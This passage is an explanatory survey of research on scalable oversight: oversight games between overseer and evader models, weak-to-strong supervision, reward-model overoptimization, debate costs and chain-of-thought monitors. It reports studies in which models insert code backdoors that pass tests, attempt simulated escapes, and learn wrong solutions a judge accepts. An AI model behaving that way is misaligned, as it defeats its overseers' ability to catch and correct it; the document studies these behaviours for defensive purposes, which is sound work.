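The 90% in these calculations is an assumption. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how well language models oversee one another, using four games between an overseer (the "Guard") and an evader ("Houdini"). The paper's online summary gives the number of models as 15 but lists 14 by name.

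Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as an overseer and one as an evader. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the evader's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400)).

The researchers had the models play each other in every pairing and chose the ratings that best fitted the results. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. That chance falls to 24% if the overseer is 200 points behind and to 9% if it is 400 points behind.

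They then compared these ratings with a measure of general ability, the models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A gap in general ability need not produce the same gap in a game. They expected game ratings to follow a line with three parts:

- Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't play the game, and its rating stays at a low plateau.
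- Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the rating rises in a straight line with slope α. Each extra point of general ability adds α points in the game.
- Above g₂, the model plays as well as the game allows, and the rating stays at a high plateau.

All three parts of the line appeared in a simple test game, in which players take turns counting up by one to four numbers and whoever says "21" wins. A player who starts with 1 and then reaches 6, 11 and 16 is certain to win, so a player able to discover this gains nothing from further ability. Some of the weaker models deviated from the line. For the oversight games, the researchers used a simpler line where the data didn't justify all three parts.

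#### The four games

In Debate, the overseer was the judge. In Mafia, the overseers were five villagers who tried to identify one secret killer through discussion and votes. In Backdoor Code, the evader altered a Python program so that it still passed the original tests but gave a wrong output for an input the evader chose, and the overseer had to notice. In Wargames, an AI tried to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tried to stop it. Another model narrated the events and decided whether the AI had escaped.

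The table shows how ratings changed with general ability. It also shows the estimated success of oversight when the final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, using the best number of links for each game.

| Game | Overseer's rating | Evader's rating | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | About flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the evader's | Rises | 13.5% |
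| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks the best by far at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would get half of all two-sided debates right. The estimate is barely better than chance if it is for one link, but if it is for two equally reliable links, each succeeds about 72% of the time. The rising line for judges came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. Engels and colleagues found similar patterns on two other sets of questions, but more capable judges did hardly any better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

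Wargames shows that a favourable slope doesn't guarantee successful oversight. More capable monitors did better and more capable evaders mostly did not, but evaders already escaped so often that oversight's estimated success rate is still the lowest of the four. The researchers warn against reading much into the escape rate, since describing an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out.

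The result for Backdoor Code is harder to interpret. The strongest evader won only about half of its games against the weakest overseers, although its general rating was 274 points higher. That was the largest gap between any two models in the study, so all the 400-point estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The lines also have no upper plateau, which probably makes the evaders in Backdoor Code look too strong. More capable models weren't better at hiding working backdoors. They won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and that advantage must stop growing when nearly all of them do. But future models might become better at hiding backdoors, which would keep the line rising.

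### The best number of links

Engels and colleagues also worked out how many links a chain should have. In the simplest case, the overseer's and evader's ratings both rise by one point for each point of general ability. Let Δ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, and let A be the overseer's lead in the game when the two players are equally capable. If the chain has n equally spaced links, the overseer in each link faces an evader that is Δ/n points more capable, and the chain succeeds with probability

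p(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − A) / 400)]^(−n).

Adding links reduces Δ/n, so each link is more likely to succeed, but more links have to succeed. The table shows the result for a gap of 800 points.

| Links | Overseer leads by 800 points | Overseer leads by 400 points | No lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 33% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 85% | 23% | 0.008% |

When the overseer has a very large lead, each link rarely fails, and the chance that the chain fails is roughly n times the chance that one link does. That is proportional to n × 10^(Δ / 400n), which is smallest when

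n = (Δ × ln 10) / 400 ≈ 2.3 × Δ / 400.

The best number of links is therefore proportional to the gap, with one link for about every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6, and the best whole number is nine.

A chain of overseers can help only if an overseer has an advantage over an equally capable evader. Otherwise, one link is best. The overseer would lose at least half of its games even against an evader of equal capability, so each added link at least halves the chance that every link succeeds, and the smaller steps between links can't make up for that.

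Some of the slopes in the actual games differ from one. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of links rises with the gap, because overseers improve faster than evaders as both become more capable. In Backdoor Code, evaders improve faster, so the best number is two for a certain range of gaps but falls back to one for larger gaps. Even with the best number of links, success in all four games falls to nearly zero at gaps beyond about 1,000 points.

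Engels and colleagues compare such figures with safety standards in other industries. American regulators require the chance of core damage at a nuclear reactor to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. For a five-link chain to fail less often than 1 in 10,000 times, each link would have to fail less often than about 1 in 50,000. Developers may also have to build a new chain for every generation of models. If each chain succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that none has failed drops to one half after 69 generations, but if each succeeds 51.7% of the time, it drops to about one half after just one.

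### From ratings to costs

These success rates are in terms of Elo points, but the cost of a chain depends on the sizes of its models. The models in the study suggest that rating and size are only loosely related. Llama 3 had a general rating of 1152 with 8 billion parameters and 1207 with 70 billion. Gemma 2 had 1192 with 9 billion and 1220 with 27 billion. In both families, a tenfold increase in size adds just under 60 points. At that rate, a 400-point gap from size alone would require a model about seven million times larger.

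Models can also get higher ratings without being larger. Llama 3.3 had a rating of 1255, 48 points above Llama 3, though both have 70 billion parameters. The difference presumably comes from better training.

The compute a chain needs depends heavily on how much of the gap comes from size and how much from better training. If size accounted for the whole gap, a 174-point link would connect an overseer to a model about a thousand times larger, and the overseer would add only 0.1% to the compute. If better training accounted for all of it, both models could be the same size, and five such links would take five times as much compute as running the top model. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a general rate, and Arena votes partly reflect which style of answer people like. In the theory, the best number of links is the one most likely to succeed, regardless of compute.

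### What the games leave out

The researchers prompted the evaders to act deceptively because they couldn't train all of the models, many of which were proprietary. They acknowledge that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. The backdoors were also simple. Most were single conditions in one file that a human reviewer would often spot, whereas a real attacker could spread a backdoor across several files or hide it in the way a program uses other software. The overseer's verdict on each program was the majority of five judgments, so the low estimate for Backdoor Code already reflects one obvious way to make a link more reliable.

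The researchers tested single links and multiplied the results. In a real chain, an overseer produced by a slightly flawed earlier link might be less reliable than one the developer had good reason to trust from the start. Its success rate in a separate test would then overstate its reliability in the chain.

A developer could avoid assuming that links fail independently by limiting each link's failure rate within the chain itself. If each of five links fails at most 2% of the time, the chance that any of them fails is at most 10%, however their failures are related. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops a protocol with formal guarantees for models that take a series of actions in deployment. The protocol combines methods for making agents act cautiously with conformal techniques, which use calibration data to limit how often errors occur. The paper presents this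 as complementary to the work of Engels and colleagues on capability gaps. Applying such a guarantee to every link would still require calibration data that resemble what each new model does, and such data are hardest to get for models more capable than any before them.

Catching a model misbehaving in a game also doesn't make that model a trustworthy overseer. If a Guard finds a backdoor, the developer still has to correct the model before using it to oversee the next one. Engels and colleagues suggest testing this with chains in which each stronger model learns from the judgments of a weaker one.

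## How much larger than its supervisor can a trained model be?

The experiment that Engels and colleagues suggest has a precedent. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from much weaker ones to study what will happen when people supervise models more capable than themselves. No such models were available, so the weak models stood in for people. In their main example, a model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, supervised GPT-4, from 2023.

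### Performance gap recovered

The experiment has three steps.

1. The researchers train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
2. They train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, meaning the best result they could hope for from the student.

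If the student ends up more accurate than the teacher, it shows weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues measure this by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copies all of the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, recovers none of it.

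The models in the study covered a ten-million-fold range of training compute. If training compute grows with parameter count N as N^1.8 to N², the largest model had roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. The table shows the results of training on the teacher's labels without any refinements.

| Task | Gap recovered | With a larger teacher | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
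| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when the two are close in size | Rises | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Stays low | Stays low |

The reward modelling task, which used comparisons of ChatGPT answers, is the closest to oversight, and its results were the worst of the three.

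Burns and colleagues think the method can work because a strong model has already learned a lot about a task from its earlier training on text, so the labels only have to get it to use that knowledge. For instance, a model that can write complicated code has probably also learned something about whether the code follows the user's instructions.

The student can also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap. But finding the peak required correct labels, which a developer wouldn't have.

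One remedy is to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made results slightly worse for small students. Passing the supervision through two models of intermediate size, each training the next larger one, helped a lot in chess, only a little on the language tasks, and not at all in reward modelling.

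Labelling with a small model takes little compute because the model only has to process the examples. Labels from a model with 0.5 billion parameters add only about 2% to the compute for training one with 8 billion. The limiting factor is the quality of the labels.

### What later experiments found

EleutherAI's *weak to strong* describes an experiment with that pair of sizes, using openly available models. The student beat the teacher on all 21 sets of language questions that left room for improvement. Most attempts to increase the gain failed, including training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers and removing the 10% of labels that looked most suspicious. The confidence reward helped on 16 of the 21 sets, which could be due to chance. Burns and colleagues also found little benefit at these sizes, so the two results are consistent.

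In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained three student models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four teacher models with 1 to 3 billion. Average accuracy across 15 tasks was 79.2% for the teachers, 82.5% for the students and 86.3% for the ceiling models, so the students closed about 46% of the gap between the teachers and the ceiling models.

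Goel and colleagues also found that the students correctly answered 72% of the questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, so the wrong labels usually did no harm. On the questions that the teacher got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the students were correct 42% of the time. The teachers were therefore giving the students some new knowledge, as well as bringing out what they had already learned. Goel and colleagues therefore argue that the usual ceiling is too low. A student that fully combined the teacher's knowledge with its own would reach about 89% accuracy.

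Without correct labels, a developer can't compute the performance gap recovered, but may still be able to estimate the student's gain over its teacher. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) show in a theoretical model that this gain depends on the student's misfit, meaning how far its answers differ from the teacher's labels after training. They suggest using the misfit to choose between possible teachers. This method relies on the assumptions of their theoretical model, since a student can also disagree with its teacher because it has learned something false.

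### How fast must the teacher grow?

None of these experiments gives a cost exponent. To get one, suppose that a model with n parameters, trained on correct labels, has an error of n^(−β) for some positive β. Suppose also that a student trained on a teacher's labels has an error equal to the teacher's error to the power g, provided the student is large enough. With correct labels, a student with N parameters would have an error of N^(−β). A teacher of size n is good enough if its labels lead to the same error:

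n^(−βg) = N^(−β),

which gives

n = N^(1/g).

The exponent β cancels out. The cost of a label is proportional to the teacher's size, so the cost exponent is 1/g. The table shows what happens when the student grows 10,000-fold.

| g | Growth of the teacher | Size of the student relative to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000-fold | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | About 2,200-fold | Rises 4.6-fold |
| 5/3 | About 250-fold | Rises 40-fold |
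| 2 | 100-fold | Rises 100-fold |

The formula is idealized. It leaves out constant factors, so it shows how fast the teacher must grow but not how large it must be at the start. Taken literally with g = 2, it implies that a model with a million parameters could supervise one with a trillion. It also assumes that g is the same at every size, and it includes only the part of the error that a better model could remove.

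*Distillation Scaling Laws* gives some support for writing the student's error as a function of the teacher's. In its experiments, students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters learned to predict text by imitating other models' predictions. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own error, and some students beat smaller teachers. But the student's error wasn't a simple power of the teacher's. Past a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student because the teacher's predictions had become too hard to imitate.

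The performance gap recovered also gives a clue to g. If the student always recovers a fixed share p of the gap, its error is

(1 − p) × teacher's error + p × ceiling error.

If p stays at 80%, the student's error is always at least a fifth of the teacher's. The two errors then shrink in proportion, so g = 1. For g to be larger than 1, the share recovered must approach 100% as the models grow. It moved somewhat in that direction on the language tasks, but not on chess or reward modelling.

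Oversight may still be affordable at g = 1, because the teacher can stay a fixed number of times smaller than the student. Suppose a developer accepts a student with twice the ceiling error, and error falls as 1/√n. At p = 80%, the teacher's error can be six times the ceiling error, so the teacher can be 36 times smaller than the student at every size. At p = 10%, the usual result in reward modelling, it can be only about 4.5 times smaller.

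The averages from Goel and colleagues correspond to errors of 20.8% for the teachers and 17.5% for the students. If the improvement came entirely from the exponent, g would be about 1.1. With g = 2, the students' error would have been 4.3%. But a single pair of averages can't distinguish the effect of an exponent from that of a constant factor, and nobody has fitted g over a wide range of language models.

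The formula is less helpful when the teacher is a person, because people don't become more accurate as N grows. If people are wrong 10% of the time and g is 2, the student's error can't fall below 1%, however large the student is.

### What theory says about the exponent

Mathematicians have studied this question in models simple enough to solve. The results depend on why the teacher makes mistakes.

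*High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) studied linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The regression is "ridgeless", meaning it has no penalty on large weights, and the student has more features than training examples. The paper found that a student can learn better from a well-chosen teacher's labels than from correct ones. The ideal teacher gives extra weight to the most informative features and less to the rest, which counteracts a bias in how the student learns.

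However, the teacher's labels don't change how fast the error falls as the number of examples grows. In one setting, the error falls as one over the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as many examples reduce it tenfold, whether the labels are correct or come from the best possible teacher. This result compares two ways of training the same student, so it doesn't determine g, which compares a student with its teacher.

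*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares students with their teachers. Both are random-feature models, which are two-layer neural networks whose first layer stays fixed at random values while training adjusts the second. The "ridge" in the title is a penalty on large weights. The teacher learns from a limited number of correct labels with random noise added, and the student learns only from the teacher.

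The student's error can fall faster than the teacher's as the number of correct labels grows, and can even fall at the best possible rate when the teacher's error doesn't fall at all. This happens when the teacher's penalty is too small, so the teacher fits noise that a student with a better penalty can smooth out. If the developer has already chosen the best penalty and number of features for the teacher, no student can improve on the teacher's exponent.

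The "strong" student in this theory doesn't have to be the larger model. With unlimited labels from the teacher, the student can improve the exponent only if it has fewer features than the teacher. Much of the gain therefore comes from correcting for a badly tuned teacher, and the developer could get the same rate by tuning the teacher properly.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for a teacher that is too small. They show that the student's error can be proportional to the square of the teacher's, which corresponds to g = 2. Their theorem, from October 2026, has these conditions:

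- Both networks are random-feature models with two layers, and the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions.
- The teacher has unlimited correct data and the best possible weights, so that its errors come only from having too few neurons.
- The student has infinitely many neurons and starts from zero. It trains on the teacher's labels and stops at the right time.
- The function they are learning is a pure spherical harmonic, a kind of regular wave pattern on the sphere. Its degree k measures how complicated the pattern is.
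- The teacher has d^α neurons, with α greater than k, so it can represent the function.
- The number of dimensions d goes to infinity, and the networks' errors match formulas that Oliveira and Paquette derived for features with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. They assume this match for the networks in the theorem, and simulations agree closely with it.

The student improves on the teacher because it learns simple patterns before complicated ones. The teacher's mistakes are mostly in patterns too complicated for it to represent properly, so if training stops early, the student learns the function without most of the mistakes. If training continues indefinitely, the student copies the teacher exactly, including its mistakes.

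In Oliveira and Paquette's formulas, the student's error is never smaller than the square of the teacher's, whatever the function, when error is measured as a fraction of the function's total variation. According to their paper, Medvedev and others had already proved the same limit for the networks themselves.

The theorem also shows how much the constants matter. Ignoring fixed factors, a teacher with m neurons has an error of d^k / m. The student's error is the square of that, which a network trained on correct labels would reach with

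N = m² / d^k

neurons. For d = 100, k = 2 and a teacher with a million neurons, N is 100 million. The teacher's size grows only as the square root of N, but in this case the student is equivalent to a network 100 times larger than the teacher, not a million times larger.

The gain can be smaller for a function that mixes simple and complicated patterns. In one example, the best time to stop training for one pattern is too late for the other, and the student's error is the teacher's error raised to the power 5/3. In another, the teacher has too few neurons to learn a small but complicated part of the function. The student can't recover what is missing from the labels, so it improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor.

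This agrees with the result of Wu and colleagues, although both results are for a teacher that is in some sense optimal. A larger student can contribute capacity that the teacher lacks if the teacher is too small, but it has no additional information to draw on if the teacher makes mistakes because correct labels are scarce. A shortage of reliable human judgments is closer to the second case.

All of these models are very different from language models. Their students start with no knowledge, whereas the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments had already learned from an enormous amount of text, which is the usual explanation for their success. Random-feature models also can't learn new features, and learning features is much of what a language model does in training. The theory shows that g = 2 is possible in principle, but it doesn't provide an estimate of g for the models developers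 want to supervise.

### When the student searches for the teacher's mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured how well the student, a reward model, predicted people's preferences, but they did not take the usual next step of training another model to get high scores from it. That step is a harder test of a supervisor because the model being trained keeps producing new answers, and training favours the ones that the reward model overrates. Learning from fixed labels exposes a student only to the mistakes in those labels.

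*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments, then optimized a language model, called the policy, against these smaller models.

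They describe the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those it gave originally. Let x be the square root of this divergence. When the method is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, the true quality changes by

x × (a − b × x),

where a and b depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the formula is x × (a − b × log x). In both cases, quality rises at first and then falls, even though the reward model's scores keep rising. With the first method, it peaks at x = a / (2b), and the gain there is a² / (4b). Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

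A larger reward model allows more optimization before quality falls. The coefficients a and b change roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, so each tenfold increase in size changes them by about the same amount.

Enlarging the policy had much less effect. Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. True quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the reward model overrated them by almost the same amount. The larger policy gained less from the optimization because its answers were better to begin with. The reward model had only 12 million parameters, 500 times fewer than the larger policy, and a reward model with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

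If this pattern continued, the reward model wouldn't need to grow with the policy, and the cost exponent would be zero for a given amount of optimization. That would be strong evidence against McAleer's expectation that capable models will outsmart smaller monitors, but two policies from 2022 that differ fivefold in size are very weak support for that conclusion. The experiment also couldn't detect flaws that the 6-billion-parameter judge missed.

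*Direct alignment* methods train the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, but this doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

More recent work gives a clearer answer about the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider M comparisons between pairs of answers and a policy that may move away from the original by a KL divergence of at most K. They prove that the gain in true quality is at most

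σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers and p is the fraction of them that are relevant to a given question. They also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this limit.

The gain stops growing once K passes the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a developer needs exponentially more comparisons to make use of a larger K. Raising K from 5 to 10, for example, takes at least about 150 times as many. Raising the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 increases the possible gain by only about 25% if p is close to 1.

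Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by training reward models of three sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model judged the comparisons in place of people. The formula fitted well at all three sizes. All the answers came from a single 4-billion-parameter policy, so the experiments don't show what happens when the policy grows.

The size of the policy doesn't appear in the theorem either, so the number of human comparisons can stay constant as models grow if developers optimize them all by the same amount. If larger models get more reinforcement learning, and K rises as a result, the number needed could grow very quickly. A developer can avoid some of this growth by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, since the theorem assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowing which answers are good.

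### Mistakes that teacher and student share

The main obstacle to supervision by a much smaller model is that both models may make the same mistakes. Suppose a teacher labels code changes as safe or unsafe and is wrong about 10% of them. If the mistakes are random, 90% of the labels for any kind of change are right, and a student can learn the correct rule from them. If the teacher instead always misses backdoors spread across two files, it labels all of them as safe. The student will correct these labels only if it has a strong tendency to recognise the backdoors anyway.

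Goel and colleagues measure this kind of overlap with a score called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82%, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, CAPA is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions. The full version also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

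Across the 12 teacher-student pairs, the student gained less on tasks where its CAPA score with the teacher was higher. The correlation was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for differences in accuracy. The researchers couldn't vary similarity on its own, so they haven't shown that it causes the smaller gains.

They then compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance.

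Models used as judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues found this in all nine judges they tested, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

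Shared mistakes can keep g at 1. Suppose a student shares a fraction s of its teacher's mistakes and corrects the rest. Its error is then s times the teacher's. If s stays constant as the models improve, the two errors shrink in proportion, and the teacher has to grow as fast as the student. If s rises, the student's advantage disappears. For g to be above 1, s has to fall towards zero.

The trend among the 130 models is a bad sign, but it doesn't show that s is rising, because each comparison was between models of similar accuracy. A teacher and a much larger student may have less in common. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students. A teacher closer to the student's level may therefore give more accurate labels but share more of the student's blind spots.

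Human teachers could be worse in this respect. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models may not have already known how small language models make mistakes. Future models will have learned a lot about human mistakes from human writing, which could make those mistakes easier to copy. The students' earlier training also included many examples of people doing the test tasks well, and there may be no such examples for tasks beyond human ability.

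EleutherAI's researchers conclude that developers can't just trust the student to generalize correctly, and need labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision to check it. For a student that reviews code, experts could investigate a random sample of its verdicts. If they found no mistakes in about 300 verdicts, the rule of three would put the student's error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The number of investigations doesn't depend on the student's size, but each one may take longer as the code gets harder to understand.

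## What do AI judges and monitors cost in use?

Experts can't investigate everything a model does, so developers leave most of the routine checking to AI judges and monitors. The compute these judges and monitors use depends on how large they are and how many tokens they process.

### Debates between real models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had pairs of models debate questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a tool marked the quotes that matched the text. The judge couldn't read the story and had to choose between two answers based on the debate. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. With consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, AI judges were right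 54% of the time and human judges 78%.

The judges in that study lacked information, but an overseer may also lack ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested both kinds of gap on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using about five million model calls. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, the benefit was small or absent. Using more compute to add turns or pick the best of several arguments made little difference.

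In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael concluded from results like these that models weren't yet very good at debating or judging. Michael expected debate to need as much investment as companies already put into training on human feedback.

Judge accuracy can also be a misleading measure of how much oversight the money buys. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that today's models are mostly truthful, so a weak judge could score well without providing any oversight, just by believing whatever the stronger model claims. The benchmark instead measures how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one.

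*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps show when debate is worth paying for. In consultancy, judges saw a programming or logic problem and a stronger model's solution. In debate, a critic also gave a view on whether the solution was right. Debate improved the judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The critic's opening statement produced almost all of the gain, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, paying for a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap.

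The size of the judge may have mattered too. Among the open models, debate worked with a debater of 122 billion parameters and a judge of 35 billion, a ratio of 3.5. It failed at ratios of 6 and about 9. If judges always had to be at least a fixed fraction of the debater's size, their cost exponent would be 1. But three pairings are too few to establish such a rule, especially since the judges that failed also did much less checking once a critic was present.

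Using more judges is not necessarily a substitute for using better ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. About half of the judges started with a false belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above guessing. Results for individual AI judges were mixed, with GPT-5.2 improving from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 apparently declining from 85% to 79%. Panels of three to seven AI judges brought no significant improvement, so a developer could pay for seven judgments and get no more accuracy than from one.

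### Training with debate

Debate is mainly meant for training models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. One copy of the model, Alice, solved a mathematics problem, and another, Bob, criticised the solution. The judge then decided whether Alice's answer was correct.

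Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between those two results, although the judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. Without Bob, it fell because Alice learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

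Debate also increased the compute needed for training. Half of each batch trained Bob instead of Alice, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so the model needed more steps to reach its peak. The judge gave eight verdicts on every solution, with or without a debate. Bob's critiques had to stay under a limit of 50 to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, they grew much longer and Bob won almost every time. A short critique takes less compute but may not have room to explain a subtle error.

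When the researchers weakened the judge, letting Alice reply to Bob nearly made up for the loss of accuracy. A developer can therefore use a weaker judge if the stronger model does more of the work. That doesn't necessarily save money, since each token from the stronger model costs more.

### The token cost of a debate

The protocol of Khan and colleagues is detailed enough for a rough estimate. Two debaters each write up to 150 words, or about 200 tokens, in each of three rounds. Before writing, they read the story, which has a median length of about 7,000 tokens, and all the arguments from earlier rounds. The judge reads the finished debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time, because AI judges tend to favour one place in the order. For comparison, suppose a single model reads the story and writes a 200-token answer.

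| Step | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7,000 + 200 | 7,200 |
| Debate, round 1 | 2 × (7,000 + 200) | 14,400 |
| Debate, round 2 | 2 × (7,000 + 400 + 200) | 15,200 |
| Debate, round 3 | 2 × (7,000 + 800 + 200) | 16,000 |
| Judge | 2 × 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Whole debate | | 48,000 |

The debate takes about 6.7 times as many tokens as the direct answer. This figure excludes the instructions and the private notes that debaters write before each argument. For current reasoning models, private reasoning could be the largest part of the total token count.

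The judge accounts for only 5% of the tokens, so if all the models started at the same size, shrinking the judge would reduce the cost by at most 5%. The debaters are as large as the overseen model, so a debate of fixed length has a cost exponent of about 1 however small the judge is, as in the theoretical protocols.

Most of the other tokens come from reading the same story six times. If both debaters are copies of one model, the system can store the processed story and earlier arguments and reuse them. The debate then needs only about 11,400 newly processed tokens, 1.6 times as many as the direct answer. But Khan and colleagues got their best results by generating 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the most persuasive. Without reuse, that takes over 100 times as many tokens as the direct answer, not counting those used by the model that picks.

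A single critique uses far fewer tokens than a full debate. The critic reads the story and the answer and writes 200 tokens, which makes 7,400 tokens read and written, so the answer and critique together use about twice as many tokens as the answer alone. If Elasky and colleagues' result holds more widely, a single critique would provide most of the benefit of a full debate.

A commentator used a language model to informally estimate the cost of debate in the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues. It came to 8 to 10 times the cost of asking the question directly, assuming all the models cost the same. A member of the research team replied that this is the cost of using debate for every answer, while the aim is to train models with debate and spread the cost over later use. For example, a million training debates of 48,000 tokens each, spread over ten billion answers, add about five tokens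 per answer. Debates could still be used to check answers in deployment, where the full multiple would apply.

### Measuring monitors

Monitors are usually cheaper than debates because they need no arguments from the overseen model beyond what it writes anyway. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the most extensive set of tests so far. The full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, was a spotlight at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. A model's monitorability is how well a monitor can predict something about its behaviour, and the paper measures it with three kinds of test:

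- Intervention tests change the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to recognise whether the hint influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires a certain theorem. The monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests concern a feature of the result that researchers can check separately, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict that feature.

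The score, called g-mean², combines the share of real cases that the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases that it clears. In its basic form,

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 80% of innocent behaviour scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all behaviour at random scores 0.25.

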